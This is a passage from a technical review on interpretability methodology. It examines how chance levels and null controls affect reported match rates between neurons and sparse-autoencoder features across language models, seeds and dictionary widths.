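Comparing each unit with the null scores of all the units together takes less computation. Twenty shuffles of 98,304 neurons give almost two million null scores, so p-values can be as small as 0.0000005. Apart from the added one, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values is the same as using the decoy estimate with π₀ = 1. In both cases, the researcher divides the expected number of null units above a cutoff by the number of real units above it.

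Pooling works if all units have similar null distributions, but units differ in how often they fire, how unevenly they fire and how slowly their activations change. In the earlier example with 150 passages, a tenth of the 16,384 candidates were constant within each passage. Suppose a tenth of the target units are too. By chance, these slow units have a best match of about 0.26, and fast units have one of about 0.03.

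If an unrelated slow unit has a best match of 0.26, that score is higher than half of the unit's own null scores, so its p-value should be about 0.5. Its p-value against the pooled null scores is about 0.05, because nine-tenths of those scores come from fast units. A fast unit with a best match of 0.15 is far above its own chance level, but its pooled p-value is about 0.1 because nearly all the slow units' null scores are higher.

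The overall false discovery rate can still be correct, because the pool contains the same mixture of units as the real comparison. Suppose a researcher declares 2,000 matches, of which 100 are false and 200 involve slow units. If all 100 false matches involve slow units, then half of the slow units' matches are false, even though the overall rate is 5%. This matters if the researcher then studies slow units, such as those that follow a topic.

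Pooling only within groups of similar units reduces the problem. The groups should be specific to each layer and dictionary, because firing rates can differ a lot between them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* restricts its test to features with firing rates in a certain range. Two dictionaries trained on different layers of Pythia-160M had 6,144 features each, but one had 3,772 features in that range and the other had only 1,248.

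Another option is to run about 50 shuffles, standardize each unit's null scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and pool the results across units. This works if the units' null distributions differ only in centre and width. It doesn't work well for features that fire only a few times, because their null scores take just a few distinct values.

### Matches in several networks

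Requiring a match in several networks may remove false matches, but how much it helps depends on how the researcher combines the networks and where the false matches come from.

Averaging can hide a missing counterpart. If a neuron has an excess of 0.9 in three networks and zero in the fourth, its average is 0.675, which passes Gurnee and colleagues' cutoff. Its minimum is zero, so it fails a test that requires a match in every network. This test becomes stricter with each added network, so match rates based on the minimum are comparable only between studies with the same number of networks.

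The pairwise rule of Nandan and colleagues does not establish how many neurons match in all four networks or how many match in at least one. An average of 5.71% per pair is consistent with 0% to 5.71% of neurons matching in all four and 5.71% to 22.8% matching in at least one. Reporting how many neurons match in one, two, three and four networks would remove the ambiguity.

A researcher can test whether a unit matches in every network by using the largest of its p-values. If the unit is unrelated to even one of the networks, the largest p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Shuffling all the networks and comparing the average score tests only whether the unit is related to at least one of them.

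If false matches were independent across networks, a unit with a 10% chance of a false match in each of four networks would match by chance in all four only 0.01% of the time. But even sampling noise may not be independent across networks. Suppose a unit in network A happens to fire in the same passages as an unrelated feature in network B. If network C has a copy of that feature, the coincidence will occur there too. Permuting the documents in the same way for B and C keeps this dependence in the null, while using different documents for each network makes the noise close to independent.

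Structural overlap is harder to remove, because it can recur in every network and on any text. If overlap always pushes the same 10% of units above the cutoff, those units still pass when a match is required in four networks. Averaging the scores gives a more precise estimate of the overlap but does not reduce the overlap itself.

Real match rates also don't fall as they would if the trials were independent. Li tested each of 640 features against its match in four other SAEs. The table compares the number of features that passed in all four with the number expected if each pair passed independently at the same overall rate.

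| Setting | Pairs that pass | Expected in all four SAEs | Observed in all four SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 0.1 | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 19 | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 153 | 368 |

The surplus shows that some features are much more likely to pass than others. We would expect this if SAE training reliably finds certain features, but persistent overlap would produce the same pattern. In Li's experiment, overlap is an unlikely explanation because almost no control pairs passed.

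Gerasimov and colleagues found an even clearer pattern with 96 SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. If every feature had the same probability of reappearing, nearly all would reappear in 59 to 84 of the 95 other runs.

Features without a counterpart also tend to stay unmatched as more SAEs are compared. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two SAEs, 58% of features had no counterpart. If each further SAE gave every feature an independent chance of a match, only about 1% would still have none after eight comparisons. The actual figure was about 35%. They also found that a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so some features might remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

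Adding networks can't replace a baseline that measures structural overlap, because that overlap can persist across networks just as real matches can. A researcher who wants neurons with matches in every network can subtract the random-rotation baseline for each network, then take the smallest excess across networks.

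## How do published match rates compare with their chance levels?

Published match rates range from about 1% of neurons to more than 90% of dictionary features. The table below compares the main ones with the best match expected by chance. The highest rate comes from a dictionary of only 15 features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 5 to 50 features to sort the sentences that language models write while reasoning, and tested the 15-feature one for stability.

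The last column contains values calculated from the formulas given earlier, not published ones. Each is the score that, on average, one unrelated candidate would exceed. The cosine calculation assumes random directions spread evenly over the full width of the layer. The correlation calculation assumes independent inputs and well-behaved activations, so it accounts for sampling noise but not structural overlap, and its values are too low for units that rarely fire. The entry for the 15-feature dictionary assumes a layer at least 1,536 dimensions wide, the width of a smaller model in the same study.

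| Comparison | Candidates | Inputs or dimensions | Pairing rule and threshold | Reported result | Null or baseline reported | Calculated chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 medium neurons, model seeds | 98,304 | 100 million tokens | Many-to-one, average excess above 0.5 | 1.27% | Random mixtures, already subtracted | 0.0004 |
| Nandan and colleagues, GPT-2 small neurons, model seeds | 36,864 | 5 million tokens | Many-to-one, excess above 0.5 per pair of models | 5.71% | Random mixtures, already subtracted | 0.002 |
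| *Towards Universality*, Pythia and Mamba features | 589,824 | 1 million tokens | Many-to-one, no threshold | Mean correlation 0.74 | Neurons, near zero | 0.005 |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Gemini and Nemotron features | 131,072 | 89 million texts | One-to-one, correlation 0.7 | 8% | – | 0.0005 |
| Lan and colleagues, features of two Gemma models | One dictionary | 22,500 tokens | Many-to-one, then filters | SVCCA score 0.70 | Random pairings, 0.009 | Needs a full rerun |
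| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M, SAE seeds | 32,768 | 768 dimensions | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines 0.7 | 42% | – | 0.14 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B, SAE seeds | 131,072 | 4,096 dimensions | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines 0.7 | 30% | – | 0.07 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M, SAE seeds | 16,384 | 768 dimensions | One-to-one, absolute cosine, no threshold | Mean cosine 0.80 | – | 0.14 |
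| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, SAE seeds | 16,384 | 768 dimensions | Many-to-one, cosine 0.7 | 75% on average | Untrained GPT-2, mostly unstable | 0.14 |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Gemini, SAE seeds | 512 | 3,072 dimensions | One-to-one, cosine 0.7 | 91.8% | – | 0.05 |
| The same, wider dictionary | 4,096 | 3,072 dimensions | One-to-one, cosine 0.7 | 87.0% | – | 0.06 |
| The same, widest dictionary | 32,768 | 3,072 dimensions | One-to-one, cosine 0.7 | 54.5% | – | 0.07 |
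| Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning model, SAE seeds | 15 | 1,536 dimensions or more | One-to-one, cosine 0.7 | 93.3% | – | 0.04 or less |

These results can't be ranked because they measure different things, and even one experiment can give very different figures. Among the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, 52.2% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, 90.2% reappeared in more than 5% of them, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of them.

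### Pythia and Mamba

The practice of comparing features with neurons dates to 2023, when Bricken and colleagues reported a median best-match similarity of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. With 4,096 unrelated candidates and well-behaved activations, the chance level would reach 0.72 only if there were about 19 independent inputs. Ordinary sampling noise therefore can't explain the features' score, though very rare features or structural overlap could explain part of it.

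*Towards Universality* extended the comparison to two architectures, using the transformer Pythia-160M and the state-space model Mamba-130M, which carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token. The two models are similar in size, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, so the researchers compared SAE features from the residual stream.

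Researchers trained one SAE after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text. Each Pythia feature could match any feature from any Mamba layer, so it had 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 candidates. The best-match correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features scored above 0.95. A repeat with RWKV, a third architecture, gave slightly lower scores.

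The researchers added two upper reference points. Matching Pythia's features to those of a second Pythia model, trained from a different seed, gave an average of 0.76, and matching them to those from a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia gave 0.81. A separate comparison of Pythia's neurons with Mamba's internal activations found almost no similarity. The researchers concluded that most features are similar in the two architectures.

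The reference points show that changing the architecture lowers the score only a little more than changing the model's seed does, but they don't show what unrelated features would score. A score of 0.74 would be 91% of the way from chance to 0.81 if unrelated features averaged zero, but only 36% of the way if they averaged 0.70.

Subtracting a reference point from each feature's score doesn't solve this. For 90% of Pythia's features, the difference between the score against Mamba and the score against the second Pythia was between −0.22 and 0.14. For more than 60%, it was close to zero. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that these features persist across architectures, but a feature with no counterpart in either model would also have a difference close to zero, because its two scores would be similar.

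The neuron baseline suggests that a million tokens are enough to keep sampling noise low for units that are active most of the time, but dictionary features are active much less often, so their chance level can be far higher. The neuron comparison also can't measure how similar two sparse features would be simply because both models read the same text.

#### How much of the 0.74 could be noise?

For well-behaved activations and independent tokens, the chance level is about 0.005. The tokens are not independent, but even if each document counted as a single observation, the chance level would be only about 0.15. This assumes that the researchers cut documents at 1,024 tokens, as they did when training the SAEs, so the sample contains at least 977 documents. Mamba's extra layers have very little effect, since doubling the number of candidates raises the chance level by about 3%.

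Rare features are a bigger concern, because *Towards Universality* gives no minimum number of firings. If a feature and all 589,824 candidates each fired on one random token, the feature would have a perfect match 45% of the time. If they each fired on every token in three of the 977 documents, the best match would almost always be at least 0.67. With ten documents each, the best match would usually be 0.3 or 0.4.

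These are worst cases, since most features are not that rare. In Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M dictionary, about 84% of features fired more than 54 times per million tokens. The SAEs in *Towards Universality* use a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, which Song and colleagues found leads to more very rare features. Coincidences could therefore raise the average somewhat, but they probably don't account for most of it.

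The layers of the matched features also suggest that the matches are not due to noise alone. A feature from layer l of Pythia usually matched one from around layer 2l of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. Structural overlap might explain this, because layers at similar depths probably represent similar properties of the text.

#### Simple features

The researchers inspected matched pairs and found that the correlations above 0.95 mostly came from very simple features, which typically fire on individual tokens such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both members of a pair fired on the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. Features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Ratings by the language model GPT-4o showed the same relation between simplicity and similarity.

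The results of Heap and colleagues suggest that single-token features should be easy to match even between untrained networks. An untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba might therefore share many of the features that score above 0.95 here. Those matches would be real, but they would not be evidence that the trained models had learned the same things.

The average also depends on how many simple features each model has. Scores fall in Pythia's later layers, where features are more complex. Matching from Mamba to Pythia gives higher scores than the reverse, which the researchers attribute to Mamba's larger share of low-level features. To separate learned similarity from similarity caused by shared text, they could repeat the comparison on untrained models or shuffle activations among occurrences of the same token.

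### Dictionaries trained on the same network

Comparisons between SAE seeds use decoder directions in a shared space, so the chance level doesn't depend directly on tokens or firing counts. For the dictionaries in the table with 512 features or more, the chance level is between 0.05 and 0.14, far below the usual cutoff of 0.7.

Those values assume evenly spread directions, but they would stay below 0.7 even if the directions were much more concentrated. The chance level reaches 0.7 only if the directions fill about 14 dimensions or fewer with 512 candidates, about 23 with 16,384, and about 29 with 131,072. The least reproducible features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study had an effective rank of 450 to 500. Local crowding could still bring some unrelated features close together, but it would have to be extreme to explain match rates of 40% or more.

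The matches give some evidence against crowding. If unrelated features often passed the cutoff, many features would have several partners above it. Exclusive matching discards every pair in which either feature has another partner above the cutoff. If half of all features had at least one such partner by independent chance, it would leave only about 17% of features matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, exclusive matching barely lowered the match rates between data sets. This evidence is weaker if the features in each dictionary are more spread out than independent features would be, because chance matches would then also have fewer competing partners.

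#### Average similarity

Song and colleagues paired the features of SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M one to one by absolute cosine, then averaged the similarity over all features instead of counting those above a cutoff. Taking the absolute value lets a feature match a candidate that points in the opposite direction, which has the same effect as doubling the number of candidates. The chance level is then about 0.14, compared with the reported average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs.

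The 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. For each type of SAE, the researchers tried several settings and reported the one with the highest similarity across three runs. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that high consistency is possible, but 0.80 would be a misleading estimate of how similar two SAEs with ordinary settings are.

An average also doesn't show that some features have no counterpart. In this comparison, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, while 345 pairs, or about 2%, were below 0.195, which is not far from chance. A language model rated the similarity of the paired features' automatic explanations on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.113. The ratings cover only 20 pairs per group, but they support the view that pairs with high cosines are genuine matches.

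One of the paper's synthetic tests has a much higher chance level. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions and measured how well SAEs with 16 features recovered them. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE scored 0.63. But 16 random directions would score about 0.58 to 0.68, because the space has so few dimensions. The standard SAE therefore did no better than chance, so the difference between the two types is larger than it appears from the raw scores.

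#### An untrained network as the null

Random directions are a weak null for trained dictionaries, as the previous controls showed. Gerasimov and colleagues used a stronger one by repeating their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the same architecture and SAE settings. Over a wide range of cosine cutoffs, far fewer features were stable than in the trained GPT-2, and most were unstable. Training SAEs on similar text is therefore not enough to produce the stability they found in the trained model.

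The control doesn't isolate the effect of training. An untrained network may have many more directions that are about equally useful to an SAE, so each run could learn a different subset. Its activations also have a different covariance from the trained network's. Training an SAE on Gaussian data with the trained network's mean and covariance would control for the difference in covariance, as Li did for image encoders.

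*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* includes a covariance baseline, but only for dictionaries trained on different data sets. The baseline uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they explain. Most pairs of data sets shared almost none of their PCA directions, and no pair shared more than 15%, so the SAE matches don't simply reflect shared principal axes. But when several axes explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another, so PCA may match poorly even if SAEs trained on Gaussian data would match well.

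#### The 15-feature dictionary

Venhoff and colleagues trained their 15-feature SAE on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using activations averaged over each sentence. They retrained it from five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, and the average cosine similarity was 0.886.

With so few features, an SAE may mostly find the directions in which sentences vary most, and those directions would recur from seed to seed even in Gaussian data with no sparse structure. Venhoff and colleagues describe the small SAE as learning the components that best explain the variance, and they attribute its stability to the geometry of the activations. Random directions are therefore the wrong baseline, although they would never match this well in such a wide layer. The 93.3% shows that the categories don't depend much on the seed, but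 it doesn't show whether the model has 15 distinct reasoning mechanisms.

They contrast their rate with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs. The two studies differ in dictionary size, but Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter matching rule, and their SAEs represented single tokens.

### Dictionary width

Widening a dictionary raises the chance level but often lowers the match rate. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows both effects with a single matching rule. Its SAEs describe embeddings from a Gemini model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. Increasing the dictionary from 512 to 32,768 features raises the chance level from 0.05 to 0.07, while the match rate between seeds falls from 91.8% to 54.5%. Chance can't explain this fall, as was also the case for the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose.

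The number of matched features rises with width, from 470 at a width of 512 to 3,564 at 4,096 and 17,856 at 32,768. So the wider dictionaries contain many more features that recur, but also many more that don't. This fits the study's theory that larger SAEs recover more of the common features in the data, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in the match rate is due to width itself.

The number of features the SAEs kept active per text also changed with width, from 32 at the two smaller widths to 64 at the largest. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, going from 32 to 64 active features at a fixed width of 16,384 lowered the share of stable features from 61.9% to 52.2%. A similar drop here would account for almost a third of the fall between 4,096 and 32,768 features, though the two studies measure stability differently.

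Training per feature also fell as width increased. Each of these SAEs was trained on about 2 billion embeddings, counting repeats, so the average feature was active about 128 million times during training at a width of 512 but only 4 million times at 32,768. More training would probably raise the match rate at the largest width, but perhaps not to the level of the smallest. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

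Song and colleagues used artificial data to show how SAE width could affect reproducibility itself. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to those learned from another seed. Each run had more features than it needed, and the extra ones could differ between seeds. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because no run had enough features to represent all the true ones. Both too much and too little width can reduce agreement between seeds. Chance may account for part of all four scores, as it did in the 8-dimensional test.

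The share of stable features can differ widely between SAEs of the same width, even though the chance level for random directions is the same. With 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share ranged from 49.9% for one TopK SAE to 81.0% for an SAE with a sparsity penalty. Higher stability did not mean a better dictionary overall, since the more stable SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the less stable one.

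### Where a stricter null could change the result

In the decoder comparisons with thousands of features, chance alignment of random directions is very unlikely to change the overall result. An SAE trained on Gaussian data might reproduce some of the matches, especially along high-variance directions. The results from untrained GPT-2 and Li's Gaussian control suggest that it would not reproduce most of them, although neither comparison included the exact dictionaries in the table.

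The neuron match rates reported by Gurnee and colleagues and by Nandan and colleagues already exceed a structural baseline, but they could still fall if the null kept the neurons sparse. The advantage in Lan and colleagues' Gemma comparison could also shrink if the null repeated the partner search and the filtering.

Sampling noise has less effect on the cross-model result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. The paper compares features from Gemini embeddings with features from Nemotron, an embedding model based on Llama, on 89 million texts. At most 128 of 131,072 features are active on each text, so the average feature fires on at most 87,000 texts. About 11,000 features (8%) had a one-to-one partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5.

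Some matches could still arise from the structure of the text collection, which spans 13 data sets and several languages. Two features that both respond to texts from one data set would match even if they represented different aspects of it. Shuffling texts only within each data set and language would show how many matches depend on differences between these groups. The cutoff may also exclude real counterparts. For example, two features with a correlation of only 0.35 both responded to texts that clarify what a term means.

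For *Towards Universality*, a stricter null could change the share above 0.95 much more than it changes the conclusion that the two models' features are related. The published averages are not enough to judge how much the share would change, because they omit the number of documents in which each matched feature fired and the scores that untrained versions of the two models would give.
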